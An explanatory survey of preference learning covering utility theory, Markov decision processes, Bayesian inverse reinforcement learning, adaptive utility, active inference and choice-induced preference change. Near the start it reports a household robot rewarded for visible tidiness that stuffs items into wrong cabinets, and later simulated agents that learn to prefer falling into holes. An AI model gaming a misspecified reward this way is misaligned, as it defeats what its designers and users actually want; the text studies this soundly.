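# Learning Preferences in Decision Making and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

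## Specified and learned preferences: the basic concepts

Preference learning is the problem of finding out from data what a decision maker wants, and how strongly. In decision theory and economics, the decision maker is usually a person choosing among goods or gambles. In machine learning, the problem arises because an engineer needs a numerical goal for a program or robot. The learner is whoever is trying to find out the preferences, which may be a program, a researcher, or the agent making the decisions. An agent can discover its own preferences by trying things. A learner can also ask someone questions, which is called preference elicitation, or watch someone act and infer the goal from their behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The observed agent is the person, animal or program whose decisions the learner watches.

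### Why learn preferences at all

A designer can instead write the preferences down. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour. The program then looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. If the rule is wrong, the behaviour will be wrong too, however well the search works. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose owner wants a clean house with everything in its place. If the designer rewards the robot for reducing visible clutter, it may push things into the wrong cabinets and under tables. This can happen without any malfunction, because the designer wanted order but rewarded something easier to measure.

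Specifying a reward more carefully helps only up to a point, because the reward has to combine competing aims into a single number. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) uses driving as an example. Most drivers can list what they care about (speed, distance to the car in front, staying in lane), but few could say how much speed a metre of distance is worth. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, describes designing rewards by hand as slow, brittle and dominated by trial and error.

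Writing a reward function can also be combined with learning one. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a task description, derives the terms of the reward function, and then uses questions about preferences to narrow down their weights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat even a finished, hand-written reward function as one more piece of evidence about what its author intended.

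The argument for using a reward function, rather than having a program copy what a person does, is that the reward function still applies after changes that make the copied actions useless. If someone moves the cabinet, "turn left at the table" fails, but "mugs belong in the cabinet" still holds. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formalised IRL, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

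### From comparisons to utilities

A preference is a comparison between options. The notation $A \preceq B$ means that an agent finds $B$ at least as good as $A$. Comparisons carry more information than a goal, as an example in the University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* shows. If coffee takes thirty minutes, someone whose only goal is coffee has no guidance, but someone who ranks coffee above orange juice and juice above tea can consider the juice.

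The comparisons form a preference ordering if they are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$). For a finite set of options, these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for assigning numbers so that better options get higher ones. The numbers represent only the order, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 are equivalent, and averaging such numbers over the outcomes of a gamble is meaningless.

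Decision theorists use gambles to measure strength of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The zero and unit are arbitrary, so a scale from 1 to 5 with Bangkok at 4 describes the same preferences. Even flawless answers therefore leave the zero and unit undetermined, and they give a learner no basis for comparing one person's scale with another's.

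Numbers of this kind make up a utility function, and the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, the utility of each outcome $O_k$ weighted by its probability $p_k$:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(O_k).$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries have this form if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some lottery over $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$, an assumption the Cardiff lottery relied on. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.

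People often violate the independence condition. In an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$, and the second requires the opposite. No utility function fits both, so a learner that assumes expected utility will misinterpret at least one of the two preferences.

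Researchers also disagree about what a preference is. On the revealed-preference view, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. If preferences are judgements, a choice is evidence about them, but sometimes bad evidence, because people make mistakes. A learning method that allows for such mistakes needs the judgement view or something close to it.

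### Rewards, policies and action values

Utilities attach to outcomes, but a robot or an animal acts over thousands of steps, and nobody could list a utility for every possible history. A Markov decision process (MDP) gets round this by attaching numbers to single steps. It consists of:

- states $s$, the situations the agent can be in;
- actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
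- a reward function $r(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, whatever came before. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's utility from time $t$ onwards is the discounted return,

$$U_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k.$$

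With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it arrives in one step and about 0.35 if it arrives in ten.

Defining utility as a discounted sum of rewards is an assumption about preferences. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, give an alternative in which an agent collects gold coins in a maze full of traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it does not. A fixed reward for each coin would not sum to this utility.

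The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[U_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right].$$

Written without a policy, $Q(s,a)$ is the value when the agent continues as well as possible.

Suppose a mug stands on the table, its proper cabinet is two steps away, a wrong cabinet is one step away, and the task ends once the mug is in either. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. A reward function for order gives a reward of 1 when the mug reaches its proper cabinet. Carrying it there has a $Q$ of 0.9, since the reward comes on the second step and is discounted once, and putting it in the wrong cabinet has a $Q$ of 0. A reward function for visible tidiness gives a reward of 1 as soon as the mug is out of sight. Under this function, putting the mug in the wrong cabinet has a $Q$ of 1, while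 carrying it to the proper one still has a $Q$ of 0.9.

### Imperfect choice and Bayes' rule

A perfectly rational agent always takes an action with the highest $Q$. A learner who assumed as much would have to discard a correct reward function after one slip by the observed agent. The usual compromise is softmax choice:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\eta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\eta\, Q(s,a'))}, \qquad \text{or}\qquad \pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\eta\, Q(s,a)).$$

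The agent is more likely to choose better actions, and the odds between two actions depend on the gap between their values. The inverse temperature $\eta$ sets how sharply the odds change with that gap. When $\eta$ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when $\eta$ is large, it is nearly optimal. With $\eta = 5$, an agent who wants order carries the mug to its proper cabinet about 99% of the time. An agent who minds only visible clutter does so about 38% of the time, because for that agent the extra step is a mistake that loses little value.

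Jeon and colleagues derive this softmax rule by assuming only that an agent's reward is, on average, within some margin of the best available. A wider margin means a smaller $\eta$. This justifies the softmax as a default when nothing else is known about the agent's choices, but it doesn't show that people actually err in this pattern. As $\eta$ grows without limit, the rule becomes a set of constraints requiring the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative.

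With a model of choice in hand, the learner can reason backwards. Let $R$ be a hypothesis about the reward function and $D$ the observed states and actions. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The learner starts from the plausibility of $R$ before any data, multiplies it by the probability that an agent with that reward function would have acted as the observed agent did, and rescales the results to sum to one across all hypotheses. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis show that, in a known environment, the transition probabilities cancel as a separate factor because they are the same under every reward hypothesis, though these probabilities still enter through $Q$.

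In the mug case, suppose the learner initially considers order and visible tidiness equally likely, and $\eta = 5$. If it sees the agent carry the mug to its proper cabinet, the probability of the order hypothesis rises from 50% to 72%. If it sees the mug go into the wrong cabinet, the probability of the tidiness hypothesis rises to 98%. The wrong cabinet is much stronger evidence because an agent who wants order almost never uses it. These results depend on the assumed $\eta$. If the agent carried the mug to its proper cabinet, the probability of order would rise to 99% with $\eta = 50$ but stay at 50% with $\eta = 0$.

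### Experiencing, asking, watching

An agent that learns its own preferences gets its data from experience, by acting and registering how good the outcome was. For example, a person new to a city can find out which bakery she likes by trying several. Her choices determine her data, because she learns only about the bakeries she tries. She does not need a theory of rational choice to interpret anyone's behaviour, but she must assume that her reaction on the day reflects her preferences and that what she likes today is some guide to what she will like tomorrow. Ordinary reinforcement learning works this way, as does learning in active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to reduce its uncertainty and to make its observations match those it expects and prefers.

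In preference elicitation, the data are a person's answers to questions that the learner chooses. A question may be a lottery like the one over Cardiff and Amsterdam. Dharna and colleagues describe another kind, in which a person sees two video clips of a robot and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. Either way, the learner knows exactly which option the person turned down. The learner assumes that answers follow the person's utilities, perfectly or with softmax noise, and for lotteries, that the person weighs outcomes by expected utility. It also makes the easily overlooked assumption that people want what they say they want.

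In IRL, the learner observes the states an agent passes through and the actions it takes, but not its rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assume that the learner has no influence over the agent's environment, so it cannot set up situations that would reveal more about the agent's preferences. IRL also needs stronger assumptions about rationality than learning from answers to simple questions, because an action in an MDP reflects a whole plan rather than just which of two things is better. The learner must therefore assume that the agent knows how its environment works and plans well in it, or errs in a way the learner can model. Ng and Russell (2000) assumed optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and even then a large set of reward functions fits the same policy.

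Demonstrations also leave the alternatives implicit. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from all the paths the person could have taken. One demonstration can therefore be very informative, because it suggests that the person preferred the chosen path to every other. But the learner has to guess what the other paths were. For example, someone who walks around a rug because a chair blocks the direct way looks just like someone who wants to keep the rug clean.

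There is no sharp distinction between asking people about their preferences and observing their behavior. When a person switches off a robot in alarm, Jeon and colleagues interpret this as a choice between two options, even though nobody asked her to choose. They infer that she preferred the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do.

### Three meanings of "dynamic environment"

Sometimes the phrase means only that actions have lasting consequences, as when a mug put in the wrong cabinet is still there the next day. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use it this way when they contrast IRL with user modelling, which estimates the tastes of customers choosing between static options. An ordinary MDP handles lasting consequences completely, because the state changes while $\tau$ and $r$ stay fixed.

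The phrase can also mean that the rules of the environment change, for example when someone locks or moves the cabinet. The environment is then non-stationary, and $\tau$ becomes $\tau_t$. Other learners are a frequent cause, since, as Dharna and colleagues explain, one agent's evolving strategy changes what is best for the others. The preferences stay the same, but the best way to satisfy them changes, so last month's action values may be wrong even though the reward function is still right.

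The preferences themselves can also change, so that $r$ becomes $r_t$. Old data then describe what the person used to want. The product in Bayes' rule above uses the same $R$ for every action, so it is wrong even if the cabinets in the house never move.

Changed rules and changed preferences can produce the same observed behavior. If mugs begin to pile up on the counter, the cabinet may be locked, or the person may have come to like them there. The mugs could also pile up without either change if the person is still learning their way around the house.

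### Learning online

An offline learner gathers all its data and forms an estimate before it acts, while an online learner must act on its current estimate before the data are complete. Online learning suits a household robot, which would be of little use if it had to watch for years before doing anything.

Acting early has a price, which goes by the name of regret: the total value lost, by the true preferences, because the learner acted on its estimate. For a task that repeats over $N$ rounds,

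$$\text{Regret}(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( V^{*} - V^{\pi_n} \right),$$

where $V^{*}$ is the expected return of the best policy and $V^{\pi_n}$ that of the policy the learner uses in round $n$. Early losses stay in the sum, however accurate the learner becomes later. Its actions can also change what it gets to observe. A robot that already puts every mug away leaves the person no mugs to put away, and so cuts off its own evidence. It may pay to leave a mug standing now and then to see what happens, at a small cost in tidiness.

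Online learning can be necessary even when preferences are stable, because the learner may have to act before it knows them. Conversely, researchers can study changing preferences offline, using old records. When a learner has to act while preferences are changing, waiting for more data is no longer the safe option, because the data it already has are going out of date.

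## How an agent can learn its own preferences

The newcomer who settles on a bakery after trying several may have always had a taste for dense rye bread without knowing it, because she had never eaten a good loaf. In that case, her utility function was fixed and she was uncertain about it. But she may instead have arrived with no opinion about rye, rented a flat above a shop that sold it, and come to like it by eating it every morning. Eating the bread would then have created the preference, so she had none to discover when she arrived.

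Whether a person is discovering a fixed taste or forming one through experience, we would expect her to try different options at first and then settle into stable choices. The two accounts make different predictions about what would happen if her history were different. A person discovering a fixed taste ends up with the same ranking whichever bakery she visits first, provided she tries them all often enough, while a person whose taste forms through experience might have ended up with a different ranking if she had lived on another street. A person with a fixed taste can also be wrong about it, for example by believing that she dislikes rye when she doesn't, but if experience forms the preference, it is harder to say what she would be wrong about.

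### Discovering a utility that is already there

In its usual form, expected utility theory lets a decision maker be uncertain about the world but not about her own utility function. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot relaxed this in the 1970s with a theory they called adaptive utility. The utility function contains an unknown parameter $\theta$, and the decision maker holds a probability distribution over it, as she would over any other unknown quantity. To value a gamble, she averages over the possible parameters as well as the outcomes:

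$$EU(L) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta) \sum_k p_k\, u(O_k \mid \theta).$$

After each experience, the agent updates $P(\theta)$ by Bayes' rule. The expected utility of a gamble can therefore change even though its outcomes and their probabilities stay the same.

Suppose a diner knows that her usual dish is worth 5 to her. A new dish is worth either 8 or 1, and she considers the two equally likely. For a single meal the usual dish wins, 5 against an expected 4.5. If she will eat there twice, she can try the new dish first, order it again if it turns out to be worth 8, and go back to the usual one if it is worth 1. That plan has an expected value of

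$$4.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5) = 11,$$

against 10 for the usual dish on both evenings. She gives up half a unit tonight to gain one and a half tomorrow. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe this kind of exploration as an investment with a payoff in information. The more a person invests early on, the sooner she can determine the form of her utility function.

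Trying the new dish is less valuable if one meal is an unreliable guide. Suppose the kitchen has good and bad nights, so a dish worth 8 on average makes a good impression 80% of the time, and a dish worth 1 does so 20% of the time. After a good impression, the probability that the new dish is worth 8 on average rises to 80%, and its expected value on the second evening is 6.6. Trying it is still better, with an expected total of 10.3 against 10 for staying with the dish she knows. If impressions are right only 60% of the time, the total for trying it falls to 9.6, and she should stay with the dish she knows.

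These averages also assume that the 8 and the 1, which come from two different possible utility functions, are on the same scale, although each function's zero and unit are arbitrary. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) handles this problem by assuming that one option is the best and another the worst under every utility function the agent considers possible. Every function gives the best option 1 and the worst 0, so the agent is uncertain only about the utilities in between.

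In Cooke's model the agent chooses something to consume today, $c$, together with a menu $A$ from which she will choose tomorrow. She has a prior probability $\mu(u)$ for each utility function $u$ she might turn out to have. Consuming $c$ teaches her the number $u(c)$, and she discards every utility function that assigns $c$ a different number. The value of the pair is

$$W(c, A) = \sum_u \mu(u)\Big[\,u(c) + \delta \max_{q \in A} \mathbb{E}\big[u'(q) \mid u'(c) = u(c)\big]\Big],$$

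where $\delta$ is the weight on tomorrow. With $\delta = 1$ and both dishes on tomorrow's menu, the formula gives the 11 and the 10 of the restaurant example (in the example's units). The new dish wins as long as $\delta$ is above one third.

Cooke gives the example of Alice, a commuter who knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber, which she expects to like less. One morning she takes the bus, thinking she will never face this choice again because she starts a job within walking distance the next day. During the day she learns that she will stay in her current job for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. Her tastes and her beliefs about them were the same both times, and the only change was in the value of finding out how much she likes Uber. Someone who inferred her preferences directly from her choices would wrongly conclude that she preferred the bus in the morning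 and Uber in the evening. If she thinks her tastes for similar services are correlated, she could also learn about Uber by riding with its competitor Lyft, and she would want to keep Uber available for the next day even after a trip on which she didn't use it.

This is a problem for a learner who takes every choice as a sign of liking, but Cooke also shows that it can be useful. Reversals like Alice's reveal to an outsider that she is uncertain about her own tastes, and partly what she is uncertain about. An economist can measure someone's beliefs about the weather by offering bets on rain, but can't use a bet to measure Alice's beliefs about whether she will like Uber, because only she could tell who had won.

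How much an agent learns from a single trial is debatable. Cooke assumes that she learns a number for what the option is worth to her. He also discusses a rival model by Piermont, Takeoka and Teper, in which the agent has to try two things and then learns only which she prefers. This agent could not tell from one dinner that the new dish was worth 8, and would learn nothing until she had both dishes fresh in her mind.

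*Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) examines the theory's foundations and treats it as a generalisation of Bayesian decision theory, with ordinary expected utility as the case in which $\theta$ is known. It also introduces trial aversion, a counterpart of risk aversion that arises when the utility function is uncertain. The theory also applies to system failures. An operator who has never experienced a failure may know how likely one is but not how bad it would be. *Sequential adaptive utility decision making for system failure correction* (Houlding and Coolen, 2007) works out two examples in which utility depends on this unknown severity, and the best order of decisions changes when the operator can learn it along the way.

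### Tastes that stay undiscovered

*A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) shows why people who discover their tastes by trying things may never fully learn them. Sampling a new item means giving up something else, and at some point another trial is no longer worth what the person gives up for it. Choices eventually stabilise, but they may not match the person's true preferences. The loss from poor choices falls over time but may not approach zero.

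The restaurant example shows how this happens. Suppose the new dish is worth 8, but the diner initially believes there is a 10% chance of this and a 90% chance that it is worth 1. Its expected value is then 1.7, which is 3.3 less than the value of her usual dish. Trying it gives her an expected gain of 0.3 at each later meal (a 10% chance of an improvement of 3), so the trial is worthwhile only if she is planning more than twelve meals, including the trial. If she also discounts each later meal by a factor of 0.9, her expected future gains total only 2.7 even over an unlimited number of meals. She will therefore never order the best dish on the menu, although she is reasoning correctly from her beliefs.

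Delaney and colleagues find that people are less likely to learn their preferences if they are impatient, risk averse, poor or short-lived, or if the goods are rare, expensive, sold only in large quantities or unpromising at first sight. They predict that people grow more pessimistic about what they have not tried. A plausible reason is selection, since people try the goods they overrate and correct the mistake, but don't try the goods they underrate and so keep underrating them.

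Two people with identical tastes can therefore settle permanently on different dishes. Their choices look the same as those of two people whose tastes differ, or whose tastes formed differently. To separate these cases, someone would have to provide the missing trials, for instance by giving the diner the new dish free for a week. Even that would not be quite conclusive, since eating the dish for a week might create a taste for it.

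### Preferences as expected outcomes

Active inference offers a formal account of how experience could create a preference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the theory with a large group of colleagues, and its starting point is unusual. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, equate the utility of an outcome $o$ with the logarithm of a prior probability:

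$$U(o) = \ln P(o).$$

The agent expects the outcomes it prefers, and it acts to make those expectations come true. These prior preferences are separate from its model of what its actions will probably lead to, and the agent compares that model's predictions with the outcomes it prefers. For example, a hungry animal can correctly predict that staying in its burrow will bring no food. It leaves the burrow because it still "expects" food, in the sense that it prefers to have food.

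Adding the same amount to every utility changes nothing once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, but multiplying them all by a constant does make a difference, unlike in ordinary expected utility theory. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated agent with a utility of 4 for finding a Frisbee and −4 for falling into a hole. This amounts to expecting the Frisbee about 3,000 ($e^8$) times as often as the hole. Halving both utilities would cut the ratio to about 55. Utilities are measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms, so the theory can weigh what an agent wants against what it stands to learn.

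*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a practical difference between reinforcement learning and active inference. In reinforcement learning, the reward belongs to the environment, so each new environment needs its own reward signal. In active inference, the preferences belong to the agent, which would pursue them in any environment.

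An active inference agent goes through the following steps:

1. It observes an outcome and infers which state it is probably in, using a model of how states produce outcomes. It does this by minimising variational free energy, an upper bound on how surprising the observation is under its model.
2. For each plan it might follow, it predicts the states and outcomes to come. (The active inference literature calls a plan a policy, but it means a fixed sequence of actions and not a rule that assigns actions to states.)
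3. It gives each plan a score, the expected free energy, and makes plans with lower scores more probable.
4. It acts, observes what happens, and updates its beliefs.

The expected free energy of a plan $m$ has two parts:

$$G(m) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(o)\right]}_{\text{preference satisfaction}} - \underbrace{I(s; o)}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

The expectation is over the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan. The term $I(s;o)$ is the mutual information between states and outcomes, or how much the agent expects the outcomes to reduce its uncertainty about its current state. A plan scores well if it leads to preferred outcomes, reduces the agent's uncertainty, or both. The agent then chooses a plan by softmax, $P(m) \propto \exp(-\eta\, G(m))$, where $\eta$ is the inverse temperature.

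Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated rat in a maze. Food is in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in a third arm shows which. The rat has two moves per trial and can't leave a food arm once it has entered. The cue has a utility of zero because it isn't edible, but it provides $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, of information to a rat that considers both sides equally likely. For roughly the first 20 of 32 trials, the rat visited the cue and then fetched the food. Because the food had been on the same side since the first few trials, the rat gradually became confident of its location. The cue then provided little new information, so the rat went straight to the food.

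Active inference needs no separate bonus for curiosity, which its proponents count as a strength. However, the strength of the agent's preferences still determines how it trades food against information, so doubling every utility makes the agent less curious.

When nothing is left to learn, $G$ reduces to expected utility with the sign reversed, and the agent chooses much like an ordinary reward maximiser with softmax choice. Sajid and colleagues checked this in FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses an icy grid to reach a Frisbee without falling into a hole. They translated the rewards into prior preferences and compared an active inference agent with one that used Bayesian reinforcement learning. The agents averaged 99.5 and 99.8 out of 100 points. The two frameworks can describe the same behaviour as long as someone specifies the preferences in advance, but they differ otherwise.

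### Learning preferences by counting

If a preference is a probability, an agent can learn it in the way one learns any other probability, by counting. The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. It has one count $a_i$ for each possible outcome, and the expected probability of outcome $i$ is its share of the total:

$$P(o = i) = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

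Each time the agent observes an outcome, it raises that outcome's count by one. As in ordinary statistics, the counts estimate how often each outcome occurs, but in active inference the agent also uses them to decide which outcomes to aim for.

For example, an agent might start with a count of 1 for each of three outcomes: a hole, a Frisbee and plain ice. Each has a probability of 1/3, so the agent has no preference among them. After it falls into a hole five times, the counts are 6, 1 and 1. The hole now has a probability of 6/8, and its utility is $\ln 6$, or about 1.8 nats, higher than that of either alternative. If the agent had come across the Frisbee five times instead, it would prefer the Frisbee just as strongly.

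The new preference then influences what the agent observes next, and each further fall into the hole adds another count for that outcome. Suppose the agent has one reliable plan for reaching each outcome and nothing left to learn about the lake. With $\eta = 1$, softmax choice picks each plan with probability equal to the agent's preference for its outcome, so the agent heads for the hole 6/8 of the time. With $\eta = 2$, it does so about 95% of the time.

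The $\eta = 1$ case is Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The proportions always settle down, but before the first draw every possible final mix is equally likely. When $\eta$ is greater than 1, one outcome eventually takes over completely, and which one depends largely on early luck. This makes counting a clear case of preference formation, since identical agents on identical ice can end up wanting different things without either being mistaken about its own tastes.

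### The frozen lake without rewards

Sajid and colleagues ran simulations of this kind on a lake of three by three squares. An agent that reached the hole or the Frisbee stayed there, and each run lasted at most 15 moves. The researchers removed all rewards and prior preferences, then let the agents learn different things.

In 15 simulations the agent could learn how states produce outcomes but had no preferences and could not acquire any. It explored efficiently, visiting new squares without going back over old ones, and it took new routes on later runs. It explored because $G$ includes information gain, which in this version also rewards learning about the model's parameters. For comparison, Sajid and colleagues removed the rewards from an agent that used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that learns action values by trial and error, and that agent walked in circles until time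 ran out.

The next ten simulations reversed the arrangement, so the agent could learn preferences but not how the lake worked. When it came across the hole first, it fell in repeatedly, which raised its count for that outcome and led it to seek holes. If it kept arriving at the Frisbee instead, it learned to seek the Frisbee. Sajid and colleagues describe the hole-seeking agent as having watched its own behaviour and concluded, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

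In a last set of ten, the agent learned both things at once. At first it was drawn to every square because each one was informative. As its preferences sharpened, it explored less, and after five trials it went straight to the hole. The learned preferences also varied by time step, with the agent preferring safe ice for the first three steps and a particular end point at the fourth. Sajid and colleagues are inconsistent about which end point this was. They describe the agent as hiding in holes, then describe the same results as showing a strong preference for the goal.

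The grid is small and there were few simulations, so the results show that counting can produce either kind of agent, but not how often it produces each or whether the same would happen in a world with more than a few outcomes.

The counting rule makes an agent prefer what it encounters, whether or not that is good for the agent or what its designer intended. Sajid and colleagues agree, but do not consider this a flaw. They argue that reinforcement learning starts from a reward function that someone has specified, and that for that problem it is "clearly undesirable for agents to develop ulterior motives". Active inference instead addresses how a creature maintains a coherent way of life and persists over time, and by that standard a hole-seeking agent succeeds if it reliably goes to its hole.

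For designers, this defence concedes the point, because a robot meant to fetch Frisbees is no use if it has learned to prefer falling into a hole. The defence works better for organisms, but it assumes that the outcomes an agent can reach will sustain it. This is true by construction in the simulation, where the agent returns to the start after every fall. An animal that kept falling through ice would die before its count for that outcome reached six. Real creatures presumably begin with some preferences, such as for warmth or food, that a few accidents cannot override. The simulation leaves these out by starting every count at 1.

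### Strong and weak preferences

Designers who want a particular result can write the prior preferences themselves or derive them from an expert's behaviour. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say that how to write them is a neglected question. They compared four agents on a navigation task in a grid world. The agents' preferences were either hard, pulling them more strongly towards the goal, or soft, pulling them less strongly. Each type was tested with and without goal shaping, a series of intermediate goals on the way to the final one.

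In a corridor of four squares with the goal at the far end, a hard preference might put 97% of the probability on the last square and 1% on each of the others, a gap of about 4.6 nats. A soft preference might put 40% on the last square and 20% on each of the others, a gap of about 0.7 nats. Neither gives the agent any reason to prefer the third square to the second. With shaping, the probabilities might be 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so each step forward takes the agent to a square it prefers.

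Torresan and colleagues found that the agents with goal shaping performed best overall but learned less about how the environment worked, because intermediate goals favour exploitation over exploration. The researchers set these preferences by hand, so the study doesn't test preference learning directly. But it suggests that when an agent learns its preferences by counting, a preference strong enough to keep it on one path also keeps it from encountering outcomes that could change that preference.

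### Habits without preferences

Repeated behaviour can come from a habit rather than a preference. Friston and colleagues gave their simulated rat a habit as an additional option, which specified what to do next from the current state alone, whatever the time or context. The rat learned the habit by counting how often one state followed another while it pursued its goals. As these counts grew, the habit became a better explanation of the rat's behaviour, and eventually the rat followed it routinely.

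The researchers then simulated 64 trials with the food always in the same place, and switched the rat's preferences at trial 48 so that it preferred the neutral outcome. The rat carried on as before, and each repetition strengthened the habit further. When they made the same switch after 16 trials, before the habit had fully formed, the rat changed course immediately, without needing to sample the devalued food first. It later acquired a new habit that suited its new preferences.

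Psychologists use devaluation tests like this one on real animals to tell goal-directed behaviour from habit. The simulation has the advantage that the researchers set the preferences and therefore know them. After trial 48, an outside observer would have inferred that the rat preferred food when it no longer did. Without a devaluation test, the observer couldn't distinguish a rat that had learned to want the food from one that had only learned to go to its location.

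Friston and colleagues acknowledge that all these simulations are limited as evidence about living creatures. By the complete class theorem, for any behaviour and any utility function, there is some prior under which the behaviour is optimal. Since active inference treats utilities as part of the prior, some set of prior preferences will fit whatever an animal does. Friston and colleagues say the theory probably does not predict any behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They see its ability to fit any behaviour as an advantage, because researchers can describe anyone's behaviour in terms of prior preferences and compare people on that basis. But this also means that a good fit is no evidence that preferences form by counting.

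### Choosing and liking in people

Psychologists have studied for decades whether choosing something makes a person like it more. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* traces the evidence to a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm. In this kind of experiment, participants rate or rank a set of items, such as holiday destinations or paintings, choose between certain pairs, and then rate or rank everything again. Experiments have repeatedly found that the chosen item goes up and the rejected one goes down, which psychologists call spreading. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about rejecting something attractive and relieve the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so attractive.

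For about fifty years, researchers took spreading as proof that choice changes preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, then showed that the experiment would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. They assumed only that rankings reflect preferences imperfectly, that choices reflect preferences at least in part, and that researchers use the choices to decide how to count each person's result.

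A typical experiment asks people to choose between the items they ranked 7th and 9th out of fifteen. On average, about a quarter of participants choose the item they had ranked lower. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that these people had preferred it all along and their first ranking was a mistake. Suppose also that when everyone ranks the items again, the three quarters who prefer the 7th item put it three places ahead on average, and the other quarter put the 9th item one place ahead. The average gap across the whole group is then two places in favour of the 7th item ($0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 1 = 2$), the same as in the first ranking.

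The standard calculation still shows movement. For those who chose the 7th item, the gap has grown from two places to three, a spread of 1. For those who chose the 9th, that item has gone from two places behind to one place ahead, a spread of 3. The average spread is 1.5 places in favour of the chosen item, even though nobody's preferences changed, because the choice sorted people by what they liked from the beginning.

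Adding a control group that ranks twice without choosing does not solve the problem in the usual version of this comparison, because researchers exclude the participants who chose the lower-ranked item but cannot identify the corresponding people in the control group. The remaining choosers show a spread of 1 and the controls a spread of 0, and the difference is again an artefact.

Chen and Risen tested this by having participants complete both rankings before they chose, so the choice could not have caused any difference between the rankings. Spreading still appeared, which shows that the spreading in the traditional experiment can't be taken as a measure of how choosing affects liking. Chen and Risen note that this doesn't rule out such an effect.

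Later researchers redesigned the experiment to exclude the artefact. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined such studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that choices do change preferences. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* criticises a variant in which participants choose between items they have rated equally and later tend to reject the same item again. It had participants compare the items directly and found no evidence that their choices had changed their preferences. Still, a meta-analysis of studies designed to avoid Chen and Risen's objection carries more weight than a single experiment, so choosing probably does change liking, though by less than the traditional experiments suggested.

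The free-choice experiment offers encouraging but indirect support for the idea that preferences form through experience. In the frozen lake, an agent's preference for an outcome grows because it keeps encountering that outcome, whether or not it chose to. The free-choice experiment isolates the effect of choosing, and participants may revise their ratings before they have visited the holiday destination or hung the painting. It supports the general claim that a person's own behaviour influences her preferences, but not that counting is the mechanism.

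The effect also matters to outsiders trying to learn those preferences. *Does choice change preferences?* points out that using past choices to predict future ones is justified only if the pattern of choice stays stable. A learner that infers people's preferences by asking them to choose between two options may change those preferences slightly with each question.

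## Learning preferences by asking questions

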